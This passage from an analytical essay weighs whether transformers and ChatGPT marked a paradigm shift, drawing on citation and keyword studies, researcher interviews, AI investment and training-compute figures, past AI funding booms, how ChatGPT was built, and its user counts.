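Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its sources, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the sources. If 60 papers cite only the work, 40 cite both and 900 cite only the sources, the score is 20/1,000, or 0.02. A score of 1 would mean the work had completely replaced its sources.

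Ustyuzhanin and colleagues tried three such measures, including one that leaves out *c*, and all three stayed near zero. The 2014 paper that introduced attention scored 0.10 and BERT scored −0.06. They couldn't score the transformer paper because the citation database had split its record. The index hardly moved while almost half of a field adopted a new kind of network, so it is probably bad at detecting such changes. Critics had already shown that longer reference lists and gaps in databases distort it. The low scores could instead be a sign of continuity, since authors who cite BERT often cite its sources too, but that seems less likely.

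The study's main claim is that abstracts gave early warning of the shift. It counts a warning when a signal stays more than two standard deviations above its earlier average for two quarters in a row. This happened in the first quarter of 2016, 25 quarters before an index that needs five years of citations could have covered the 2017 transformer paper. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues acknowledge that 20 of those quarters are just the index's waiting period.

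Even the remaining five quarters are doubtful as a warning, because the share of papers relying on recurrence set off the alarm when it peaked. An observer in 2016 would have learned that recurrent networks were taking over the field, which is nearly the opposite of learning that they were about to be replaced. Transformers would presumably have set off the same alarm a few years later, and they are still dominant in 2026. Showing that the alarm predicts anything would require running it on many methods that became popular and counting how many soon lost that popularity.

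Criticism of recurrence and reports of its limitations are more informative about Kuhn's theory. Both moved in the expected direction, but neither crossed the threshold. This fits the view that the field had no crisis before the transformer, although researchers rarely admit doubts about their methods in an abstract. The same analysis covered computer vision's move from hand-designed image features to deep networks. There, criticism did cross the threshold, but not until one quarter after AlexNet's win.

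### Narrower topics and the year 2017

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, looked at the whole of computer science. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each of 7.2 million abstracts published between 1990 and 2025, counted how many papers shared each keyword in a given year, and measured how unequal the counts were with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 if every keyword appears in the same number of papers and approaches 1 if a few keywords take nearly everything. With the counts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ sorted from smallest to largest, the formula is:

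*G* = 2(1·*x*₁ + 2·*x*₂ + … + *n*·*x*ₙ) / (*n* × total) − (*n* + 1)/*n*

Lu and colleagues found that the coefficient was flat until 2017 and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. An invented field with five keywords and 100 uses gives an idea of the size of this change:

| | Uses of each keyword | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 10, 12, 18, 23, 37 | 0.26 |
| After | 8, 10, 16, 23, 43 | 0.33 |

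For the first row, the sum in brackets is 365, so *G* = 730/500 − 6/5 = 0.26. The most popular keyword gains six uses, mostly from the least popular ones, so keyword use narrows but is still quite varied.

The coefficient is also sensitive to rare words. Adding a sixth keyword, used once, to the first row raises it from 0.26 to 0.37, though nobody has changed topic. A growing field produces many rare keywords, so growth alone could raise the coefficient. But it stayed flat between 1990 and 2017, when computer science also grew a lot.

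Lu and colleagues credit the break to the transformer, but the break probably came too early for that. Google's researchers released the transformer paper in June 2017, BERT followed in late 2018, and both dealt with language, which is only one part of computer science. The transformer could still have contributed to the later rise. The deep learning boom is a more likely cause of the break, since free software such as Google's TensorFlow, released in 2015, had made neural networks much easier to build. The plotted lines are also three-year averages, which can shift the apparent start of a rise by about a year.

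Another group's data show no such break. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* used about 440,000 full texts to measure how much the terminology of randomly paired computer science papers differed. The papers became more alike at a nearly constant rate from 2015, and a test for a change in that rate in 2017 found no significant difference (*p* = 0.66). With only two years of data before 2017, that test could easily miss a real break. Both studies find that computer science was narrowing well before ChatGPT, and in the full texts the narrowing slowed slightly after 2022.

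Comparing subfields could settle whether the transformer caused the narrowing. If it did, the narrowing should appear first in language research, a few years later in vision, and last in theory. As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, Kuhn would also expect research to narrow once a paradigm is in place, so narrowing is better evidence of a settled field than of one in upheaval.

Their figures on careers have similar problems. They sorted authors into AI, systems or theory according to where most of their papers fell each year, and counted a move whenever the label changed. Of 918,862 moves, 53.8% ended in AI. But this figure covers all 36 years, and AI gained more people than it lost in every one of them. The AI category is also very broad, and includes research on fuzzy logic and QR codes. The other 46.2% include everyone who left AI, so the net gain was at least about 70,000 moves but may not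 have been much higher. The movement can be linked to transformers or ChatGPT only if the rate rose after they appeared.

Lu and colleagues describe the typical newcomer to AI as mid-career. But they measure age from a researcher's first publication, and the chance of moving into AI peaks 31.8 years later, when most people are in their fifties. Kuhn thought young researchers were usually the first to convert. The difference may only mean that young people who wanted to work on AI started there and didn't need to move.

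Lu and colleagues also report that peer reviewers' average confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025, across 73,089 reviews for 45 conferences. But all the reviews from before 2021 come from one conference, ICLR, so adding other conferences later may account for part of the fall. Rapid growth could also explain it, because organisers had to recruit less experienced reviewers. Neither explanation requires a change in what the field counts as a good result.

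### What word counts miss

Many claims about paradigm shifts mistakenly rely on how often researchers use a word, even though researchers' vocabulary and their work can change independently.

The term "language model" has done both. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, searched 7,650 papers from the main language conferences of 2020 to 2023. The share that mentioned language models rose from 35% to 84%, by about five percentage points at each conference, with no jump when ChatGPT came out. Meanwhile, the models that authors had in mind changed almost completely. Between the 2020 and 2023 editions of EMNLP, one of these conferences, the mentions of particular models shifted like this:

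| Family of models | Share of mentions, 2020 | Share of mentions, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and its descendants | 55% | 25% |
| Recurrent networks | 20% | 2% |
| Convolutional networks | 6% | 1% |
| GPT | 5% | 30% |

A chart of the term's popularity would show steady growth but not this turnover or the division within the field. In the papers that mentioned language models least, BERT and its descendants still made up more than 40% of model names in 2023, so two authors could write "language model" in the same year and mean systems with very different abilities.

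Zhu and Rzeszotarski did find one break. If the only change were that more papers mentioned language models, the average number of mentions per paper should have grown in step with the share of papers that mentioned them. The average stayed within 10% of this prediction for the first five conferences. It began to exceed the prediction in 2022 and was 168% above it by late 2023, although authors named particular models no more often than before. Authors were apparently making more statements about language models in general without looking at more models. ChatGPT probably strengthened this habit but can't have started it, since researchers submitted their papers for the 2022 conferences before its release.

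Different definitions also give very different totals. The count of ACL papers on "large language models" mentioned earlier found only 5 in 2022. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found 2,027 that year at 77 computer science conferences, including ACL. Besides covering more conferences, the study used an LLM to judge each abstract by its content, and it counted BERT as an LLM. Few people called BERT a large language model when it was new. According to Quanta Magazine's podcast episode *When ChatGPT Broke an Entire Field*, the magazine's own 2019 report on BERT never used the phrase.

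Searching for the word "transformer" would instead have missed most of the change. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues found the word in only about a quarter of the abstracts by researchers who had moved away from recurrence.

Word use can also change because of how people write. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* tracked 14,484 common English words and found that about 1,070 changed in frequency after 2022. "Delve", which early ChatGPT often used, peaked in 2024 and then fell sharply. These shifts show that scientists were using LLMs to write, but there was no matching change in the variety of their vocabulary or the density of technical terms. Health and life science papers seemed to become much more alike after 2022, but most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about licences, funding and data sharing that journals had begun to require.

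Reading a sample of the papers to see what a word refers to would prevent many of these mistakes. It also helps to run the same test on years when nothing important happened, because if the method finds breaks everywhere, any particular break is weak evidence of a real change.

### Whether ChatGPT caused the crisis

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Many of them used "paradigm shift" for something that happens every few years, much more often than the shifts Kuhn had in mind. After an important paper, others rush to apply its method to every available task. When the easy successes run out, people start studying the method's flaws and looking for alternatives, until one of them finds the next breakthrough.

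Even so, the interviewees described every sign expected of a Kuhnian shift. One complained that everyone "collapses on this one approach" and abandons the rest. Fine-tuning BERT for a new task had become a standard project, and later became so safe that it was hard to publish. Another interviewee knew people from linguistics departments who had left because the focus on machine learning alienated them.

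Nearly all the researchers found the field's standard benchmarks increasingly inadequate, partly because new models reached "superhuman" scores so quickly. Some thought making models larger was routine work, while others thought it produced real surprises. Most doubted the scientific value of experiments on commercial models whose workings researchers can't inspect.

Much of this happened before ChatGPT. Gururaja and colleagues found that 46.7% of the papers in the field's main archive cited BERT in 2021. Only two other papers had ever passed 20% in a year, and one was the transformer paper, with 27% in 2021. The study's interviewees were mostly at Western institutions. All had published at least three papers in the area, so the sample leaves out many of the people a crisis would have affected most, such as new students and researchers who had given up early.

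The strongest evidence that ChatGPT caused the change comes from researchers' memories of December 2022. John Pavlus interviewed 19 current and former language researchers for an oral history in Quanta Magazine (2025). Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled dread and confusion at the EMNLP conference a week after the release, and said that many of the problems people were working on had disappeared "in a day". R. Thomas McCoy said that rivals often overtook single projects, but that ChatGPT had made entire types of research either uninteresting or no longer practical for academics.

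Others in the Quanta Magazine history describe an older conflict. Liam Dugan remembered the field splitting before ChatGPT, with linguists who distrusted LLMs at one end and people who expected scale to produce general intelligence at the other. Ray Mooney said he hadn't realised that a "very conceptually wrong model" could do amazing things if trained on enough data. He was talking about large-scale training, which developers had been doing since BERT and GPT-3.

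In Kuhn's account the crisis comes first, but language researchers had mostly adopted the new methods before theirs began. The crisis came when these methods worked so well that many research problems seemed pointless. Some of the distress was about resources, since few universities could afford to train such models. Earlier models had already changed the methods and started the argument, and ChatGPT seems to have forced people who had been ignoring the argument to join it.

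It also changed what they did next. The yearly totals from Xia and colleagues make this visible once they are turned into growth rates:

| Year | Papers related to LLMs | Growth on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 503 | |
| 2020 | 1,105 | 120% |
| 2021 | 1,595 | 44% |
| 2022 | 2,027 | 27% |
| 2023 | 3,854 | 90% |
| 2024 | 7,109 | 84% |

Growth had been slowing for two years and then more than tripled. ChatGPT is the most likely reason, although GPT-4 and the first good models that anyone could download came out in 2023. By 2024, LLMs were the subject of over 60% of papers at language conferences, about 20% at machine learning conferences and about 10% at vision conferences, but very few papers in theoretical computer science.

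### Science outside computing

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* reports that trends in computer science, mathematics, physics, and the health and life sciences mostly continued after 2022. For each measure, the researchers fitted one line up to 2022 and another afterwards, and tested whether the slope had changed. The share of computer science papers using the same seven-section format, for example, grew from 1% to 19% between 2015 and 2025, but this standardisation began years before ChatGPT. Some trends did accelerate after 2022. The number of computer science papers grew much faster in most regions, teams in Asia expanded more quickly, and the number of references in biomedical papers rose faster.

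The study has only three years of data after 2022, so it could miss a change that is still accelerating. It also measures how scientists write and collaborate more than how they analyse their data.

Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, did look at methods, and found more change. They searched a large research catalogue for 255 techniques, from simple regression to ChatGPT, and found 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025 that named at least one in the title or abstract. From 2015 to 2021, deep learning became more common relative to linear and logistic regression, even in medicine and the social sciences, where researchers had valued models they could interpret. After 2022, the fastest growth was in commercial LLMs, for which a scientist controls only the prompt and can't report how the company trained the model. Méndez Isla and colleagues argue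 that this changes what a discipline accepts as knowledge, because accurate predictions begin to replace explanations that others can check.

That would be a change in standards of the kind Kuhn described, but the evidence for it is indirect. An abstract that mentions ChatGPT may be about students who use it, with no LLM in the analysis. The older methods declined mainly as a share of papers, and logistic regression is still the most common technique in the whole collection, at 11% of papers. Reviewers' reports would be a better source because they would show whether medical journals now accept predictions from a closed model where they once asked for an explanation.

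## What the investment does and does not show

Spending on AI rose greatly after ChatGPT's release, but most of the increase came more than a year later. People who cite this spending as proof of a paradigm shift often compare 2022 with the latest year, which hides the delay and leaves out an earlier boom.

### The figures before and after ChatGPT

"Investment in AI" can mean the money that goes into AI companies, or the money that large technology companies spend on data centres and chips (capital expenditure, or capex). Adding the two counts some dollars twice, because AI companies use part of what they raise to rent computers from those large companies.

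| Year | All corporate investment in AI ($bn) | Private investment only ($bn) | Capex of Amazon, Google and Microsoft ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 103 | | 74 |
| 2020 | 222 | | 97 |
| 2021 | 361 | 145 | 124 |
| 2022 | 253 | 113 | 127 |
| 2023 | 201 | 104 | 127 |
| 2024 | 253 | 152 | 212 |
| 2025 | 582 | 345 | 344 |
| 2026 (plans) | | | up to 595 |

The first two columns come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Private investment is mostly venture capital and private equity, and the wider total adds mergers, minority stakes and share offerings. The capex figures up to 2025 come from an industry analyst's yearly reviews, which run from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2021) to the latest, *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. These figures cover everything the three companies build, including Amazon's warehouses.

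Corporate investment shows no clear break. It grew by an average of 37% a year from 2013 to 2022 and 32% a year from 2022 to 2025. At the earlier rate, it would have reached about $656 billion in 2025, which is more than the actual total. Fast growth is easier from a small base, so keeping up a similar pace is still impressive. But private investment fell in the first full year after ChatGPT and did not more than double until 2025.

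There was a clearer change in where the money went. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI companies took $170.9 billion of private investment in 2025, nearly half of all private AI investment and over three times their 2024 figure. A few deals made up much of this. OpenAI's $40 billion round and Anthropic's $13 billion round were together about 15% of all private AI investment.

Capex did break from its earlier path. The three companies' spending grew by an average of 20% a year from 2019 to 2022. At that rate, it would have reached $219 billion in 2025 instead of $344 billion. But spending was flat in 2023. According to Platformonomics, Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, raised its capex by 45% that year, while Amazon's cloud business and Meta cut theirs. Google declared an internal "Code Red" over ChatGPT but took more than a year to speed up construction noticeably. *Webscale Market Review,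 4Q24*, which covers a larger group of companies, shows the same timing. Capex fell 3% in 2023, and its growth then rose from 26% in the first quarter of 2024 to 78% in the last.

With Meta included, the total was $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, lists the plans for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet (Google's parent company), about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. These plans add up to as much as $740 billion.

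Companies define capex differently, so comparing totals from different sources is risky. The Decoder's *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI* gives only $360 billion for the same four companies in 2025, mainly because it counts $65 billion for Microsoft, while Platformonomics, which includes equipment acquired through leases, counts $118 billion. Stanford HAI puts Google's spending that year at more than $150 billion, but the other two sources both put it at about $92 billion.

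Nobody can test OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue for a break in 2022, because neither company had much to sell before then. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. OpenAI usually reports annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. This rose from about $25 billion in early 2026 to about $50 billion at the end of September. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

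Newspapers had earlier put OpenAI's revenue figure at $70 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* attributes the difference to a method that counted gross revenue from sales through partners. Doubling Anthropic's first-half revenue gives a generous estimate of about $83 billion a year for the two companies combined, a ninth of the four giants' planned capital spending. But the data centres also serve many other customers and last for years, so the gap between revenue and spending doesn't prove the spending is a mistake.

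### Whether training compute left its trend

If ChatGPT had changed how developers build models, training compute might have started to grow faster. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in models released up to May 2024. Training compute for notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Since February 2022 it had grown 4.4-fold a year, but there were so few recent models that the interval was 1.5 to 11.8. Epoch AI concluded that the trend had held, though it couldn't rule out faster growth.

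It also fitted curves that could bend or jump at whatever date matched the data best. For notable language models, the best date for a jump was November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, but the plausible dates ran from January 2018 to November 2023. The curve with a jump also scored worse than an unbroken trend on a test that penalises added complexity. Among the ten largest language models at any time, growth slowed to roughly fivefold a year around mid-2020, once these models had caught up with the largest models in other areas of AI.

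The models that set records for training compute allow a rough check on later years. If compute rises from *C*₁ to *C*₂ in *t* years, the yearly growth factor is (*C*₂/*C*₁)^(1/*t*). Epoch AI estimates that training took 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 (May 2020) and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (March 2023). Its list of notable models gives 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025.

- GPT-3 to GPT-4: 67^(1/2.79) ≈ 4.5-fold a year
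- GPT-4 to Grok 4: 25^(1/2.32) ≈ 4.0-fold a year

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so the public reaction did not affect the first rate. The second rate is slightly lower. Two intervals can't establish a slowdown, but they don't suggest a jump either. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still gives a single growth rate for frontier language models since 2020, fivefold a year.

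The same dashboard has training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate a $10 million training run becomes a $5 billion one in five years. A steady trend can therefore look like a sudden break in a company's accounts, as in this invented case of a company whose other capex stays at $100 billion:

| Year | AI spending ($bn) | Total capex ($bn) | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 | |
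| 2 | 3.5 | 103.5 | 2% |
| 3 | 12.3 | 112.3 | 8% |
| 4 | 42.9 | 142.9 | 27% |
| 5 | 150.1 | 250.1 | 75% |

Nothing about the AI budget's growth changes in these five years, but the total hardly moves at first and then takes off.

This explains only part of the real surge. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI links the 2023 burst to ChatGPT and GPT-4. In separate work, it finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so capital spending is a poor measure of spending on training. Most likely, training continued on its old trend and became very expensive, while ChatGPT added new demand for computers to run models for customers.

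### Expectations, capability and mania

The investment can be read as a forecast by well-informed people, since cloud executives see orders that outsiders don't. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in 2026 that even $220 billion of capital spending would leave the company short of capacity, and he called the demand it already had for 2028 "striking" (full remarks in Hindustan Times' *The new maths*). Executives who want shareholders to accept such spending have an obvious reason to talk this way, but they also risk lawsuits if they invent customers.

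Some of that demand is circular. As The Decoder explains, the large companies invest in AI start-ups, which spend the money on cloud services from their investors. That revenue then helps justify more construction. A company that cut back would also seem to be losing confidence, which could hurt its share price. And a business can expect good returns without a new paradigm, or spend heavily just to protect its existing products.

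Google's record is evidence against treating capex as an informed judgment of the transformer. Google researchers invented the architecture in 2017, and the company was training large language models well before ChatGPT. Yet its capex fell in both 2019 and 2020, according to Platformonomics. The people who knew the most about the transformer evidently didn't think it called for a building boom.

The investment can also be seen as a cause of later progress in AI. Ho and colleagues credited scale with 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models, and scale costs money. Larger clusters of chips have probably been the main source of growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025). On this reading, some of what models can do in 2026 exists because ChatGPT's release led investors to fund it. The release would then matter a great deal to the history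 of AI even though it contained no new technique. The spending and the later capabilities would also not be fully independent evidence, because the spending helped produce the capabilities.

The cash flows give some support to the third reading, that this is a financial mania. Epoch AI found that capital spending at five large companies had grown about 70% a year since GPT-4's release, while cash from their operations had grown 23% a year. At those rates, capital spending as a share of operating cash grows about 38% a year (1.70/1.23 ≈ 1.38) and doubles in a little over two years. Epoch AI expected capital spending to overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in that quarter Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) each spent more on capital projects than its operations brought in. On 30 October, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than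 $1 trillion in value, partly because of fears about this spending.

Other figures fit a mania less well. Anthropic's operating loss shrank from 184% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to about 4% in the first half of 2026. Of its reported net loss of $80.7 billion, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable. S&P Global (2026) also finds that, relative to earnings, the rest of the S&P 500 looks historically more expensive than the companies doing the spending, whereas in a typical mania the favoured companies are the overpriced ones.

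These readings can all be true at once. Investors may have good reasons to expect returns and may be paying for real advances, but they may still build too much.

### Why a bubble doesn't settle the question

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Carlota Perez argues that financial manias regularly accompany real technological revolutions. She divides each revolution into an installation phase and a deployment phase, each lasting roughly 20 to 30 years. At the start of installation, older industries are running out of profitable projects and investors have money to spare. Early successes with the new technology attract these investors, others follow, and share prices stop reflecting what companies earn. Companies build far more infrastructure than customers yet need. After a crash, governments reform the rules, and in the deployment phase ordinary businesses use the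 infrastructure that speculation funded.

Britain's railway mania of the 1840s is a standard example of an investment bubble in a technology that still transformed the country. Parliament approved more than 250 new railway schemes in 1846 alone, and promoters never built about a third of the authorised lines. Many investors were ruined, but by 1850 the country had over 6,000 miles of track.

A crash in AI shares would therefore not refute a paradigm shift, and a boom would not confirm one, since investors have also had manias over houses and tulips. Perez's scheme offers particularly little support to people who think AI has begun a new era. She places AI within the computing revolution, whose installation frenzy was the internet bubble of the 1990s, so the present boom comes at the wrong stage of her timetable.

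The leftover infrastructure may also be less useful this time. Railway track lasted for decades, but AI chips improve quickly. Epoch AI estimates that their performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. If that continues, new chips will offer about seven times as much performance per dollar after five years. The buildings and power connections would keep more of their value.

### Heavy funding in the 1980s

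AI has attracted large sums before without gaining a lasting paradigm. By 1985 companies were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI, much of it on expert systems. Digital Equipment Corporation used the best known of these, XCON, to check that customers' computer orders had all the right parts, and estimated in 1986 that it saved $40 million a year. But expert systems became costly to maintain as their rules multiplied, and in 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed when cheaper ordinary machines matched their performance. Dhar counts expert systems as one of AI's paradigms, so the investment did follow a real change in method, but it did not make that method last.

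Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and spent more than ¥50 billion (about $400 million) on it over ten years. It planned a new kind of computer, based on formal logic and many processors working at once, that would eventually converse and translate. Its engineers built working machines, but ordinary computers improved faster. Few people had any use for the new design, and the ministry gave the software away in 1992.

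The American military research agency DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993. The goals included a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. The vehicle followed roads slowly in tests, but the programme never produced the general machine intelligence its planners had hoped for. DARPA cut back on AI in the late 1980s and moved towards faster computers, where the programme had more lasting success.

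These cases show that heavy funding does not prove a paradigm will last. They are a weaker guide to how the current boom will end, because AI companies now have far more paying customers and the spending is much larger. In 2025 the four largest spenders together averaged over $1.1 billion a day in capital expenditure, so they spent more in a day than Strategic Computing received in a decade.

The 1980s programmes also influenced one another. American officials presented Strategic Computing partly as an answer to Japan, and Britain launched its £350 million Alvey programme for similar reasons. Because the American and British governments were largely reacting to Japan, the three programmes did not reflect three separate judgements that machine intelligence was close.

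### What spending can establish

Under Kuhn's definition, investment establishes almost nothing, because it doesn't show which problems and methods researchers take as their models. It is only slightly more useful under Dosi's. A break from the earlier trend in training compute might have pointed to a new technical path, but compute stayed close to that trend.

The economic definitions give money more weight. Freeman and Perez expect a new techno-economic paradigm to need new infrastructure, and companies are building some. S&P Global calculates that five companies' share of all capex in the S&P 500 rose from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2025. But that shows a few firms preparing for a change in the economy, while the definition requires most industries to have reorganised already. For a general-purpose technology, revenue from customers in many sectors would be good evidence of wide use, but it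 would not show that those customers had become more inventive, and none of these sums measures a risk.

The investment is not a sign of a paradigm shift separate from the public excitement, though it is often listed as one. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, which tracks data centres, told CIO Dive that capital spending had "ballooned" since ChatGPT's launch, when "AI fever took hold". If that much attention would have attracted money whether or not the technology had fundamentally changed, the investment adds little evidence of a paradigm shift beyond the excitement itself.

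Some invented probabilities show the size of the error. Suppose that someone who already knows about the public excitement thinks a paradigm shift is 50% likely. If a spending boom were 90% likely after a real shift and 30% likely otherwise, seeing one would raise the estimate to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. But if the excitement made a boom 80% likely even without a shift, the estimate should rise only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

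This problem does not affect money committed before November 2022, including Microsoft's first $1 billion for OpenAI in 2019 and the cost of training GPT-4. It also affects payments from customers less if they keep renewing after using a product for a year or two, because by then they are judging the product on their own experience.

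## What the public reaction to ChatGPT does and does not show

If public excitement drove much of the spending, it matters what people were excited about. ChatGPT combined a language model, a training method, a chat window and free access. OpenAI or its rivals already had most of these before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

### What was new on release day

The underlying model was several months old. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) explained that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. The method was nearly the same as for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that the company had trained to follow instructions:

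1. People wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model on them.
2. People ranked alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would like.
3. OpenAI adjusted the chatbot's weights so that its answers scored higher with the reward model.

In the InstructGPT method, the reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and training fits the scores to this formula:

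probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

If one answer scores a point more than another, raters can be expected to prefer it about 73% of the time. The scores reflect what raters like, which isn't always what is true. OpenAI acknowledged that its raters had favoured long answers, which made ChatGPT wordy, and that this stage of training had no source of truth to check answers against.

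Training with human feedback was an older idea too. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the team behind ChatGPT, told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that it went back to an OpenAI paper about Atari games and simulated robots. His colleagues then applied it to summarising text. For ChatGPT, they mainly changed the training data, adding new conversations and turning the InstructGPT examples into dialogue.

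Chatbots had existed since the 1960s, but people generally used GPT-3 by giving it some text to continue. Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?* argues that the important change was in the prompt, which became a question that called for an answer, and that GPT-3.5 was no revolution in language models. ChatGPT was also easier to access. From November 2021 anyone in a supported country could sign up for GPT-3, but they had to pay after using up a small free allowance. More than 300 other tools used the model, according to Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?*, and most were for businesses.

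OpenAI released a closely related model, text-davinci-003, in the same week as ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* describes this model, which OpenAI had also trained with human feedback. The model was a product for developers, and few people outside the industry noticed it. The comparison is close to a natural experiment, although ChatGPT had extra training on conversations. It suggests that the chat window and free access produced most of the public reaction.

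### What the makers expected

OpenAI almost didn't release ChatGPT, according to accounts from the people who made it, collected by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI. In autumn 2022 the company had shelved the chatbot to build tools for particular fields, but it changed its mind in November after those tools failed to catch on among its own staff. "None of us were that enamored by it," Greg Brockman told Forbes. The team thought of chatbots as a minor, unremarkable area of machine learning, according to Techyes (2024), and some people wanted to wait for a better model.

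Schulman told Manke that nobody at OpenAI was very excited about ChatGPT because they already had a stronger model, GPT-4. Thirty or forty friends and relatives of the staff had tried the chatbot, and they liked it but didn't rave about it. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a November 2023 account that Willison quotes, but Brockman announced a million users within five days.

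OpenAI's staff misjudged how the public would react to ChatGPT, but that doesn't make them poor judges of the technology. They were comparing ChatGPT with GPT-4, while most other people were comparing it with voice assistants such as Siri or had never used a language model. GPT-4 was OpenAI's bigger technical advance that year, but the public didn't react to it because almost nobody outside the company had seen it.

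Schulman thinks ChatGPT succeeded because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality. He adds that it may have been slightly above a threshold because it made things up less often, and that people learned from watching one another use it.

### LeCun's judgement and the reliability threshold

Yann LeCun made similar points in January 2023. He also said that the large companies could have released models like ChatGPT but chose not to. Google, for example, had a chatbot so fluent that one of its researchers argued it was sentient. After some criticism, LeCun wrote on Twitter that he was disputing the public's belief that OpenAI was far ahead of everyone else, not attacking its work.

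His claim about the techniques was better supported than his claim about the competition. NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'* quotes him as saying that OpenAI was "not particularly advanced compared to the other labs, at all". GPT-4 was still secret at the time, and after its release in March, no rival clearly overtook it for about a year.

Meta's own record also complicates his argument. As Carpenter pointed out, the company had put two language models online in 2022. BlenderBot 3 was sometimes incoherent or offensive. About two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta took down its demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days because its answers were biased and wrong. Free access to a large language model was evidently not enough to impress the public, so the quality of the answers must have mattered too.

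A small technical improvement can make a large difference to users. Suppose that new users ask five questions each and give up at the first useless answer. These figures are invented:

- If 70% of answers are useful, 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of users get through all five.
- If 90% are useful, 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% do.

The number of satisfied users can more than triple even if the developer has discovered no new principle. So LeCun could be right that the methods were familiar while the public is also right that the product did something earlier ones hadn't.

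### How many people used it

The famous figure of 100 million ChatGPT users in two months is an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS, based on website traffic rather than OpenAI's records. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported that the analysts used data from the analytics firm Similarweb, which showed about 13 million unique visitors a day in January 2023. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gives the January total as 123 million, up 116% from December, which implies a December total of about 57 million.

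The number of unique visitors may be higher than the number of people, since someone who uses both a phone and a laptop may count twice. The monthly total also counts people who looked once the same as people who came every day. The average visitor came on only about three days in January (13 million daily visits × 31 days / 123 million monthly visitors), so many people were probably just curious.

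UBS called ChatGPT's growth the fastest of any consumer internet app in 20 years. TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram took two and a half years. But Happy Mag's *ChatGPT just hit 1 billion monthly users* (2026) notes that Meta's Threads passed 100 million sign-ups even faster in July 2023, because people could join with their Instagram accounts. Threads was an app for short posts, much like Twitter, and involved no new technology.

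OpenAI's own figures are better evidence of lasting use. They count people who used ChatGPT in a given week, and IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, lists them:

| Date | Weekly users (millions) |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 |
| August 2024 | 200 |
| February 2025 | 400 |
| October 2025 | 800 |
| February 2026 | over 900 |
| September–October 2026 | 1,200 |

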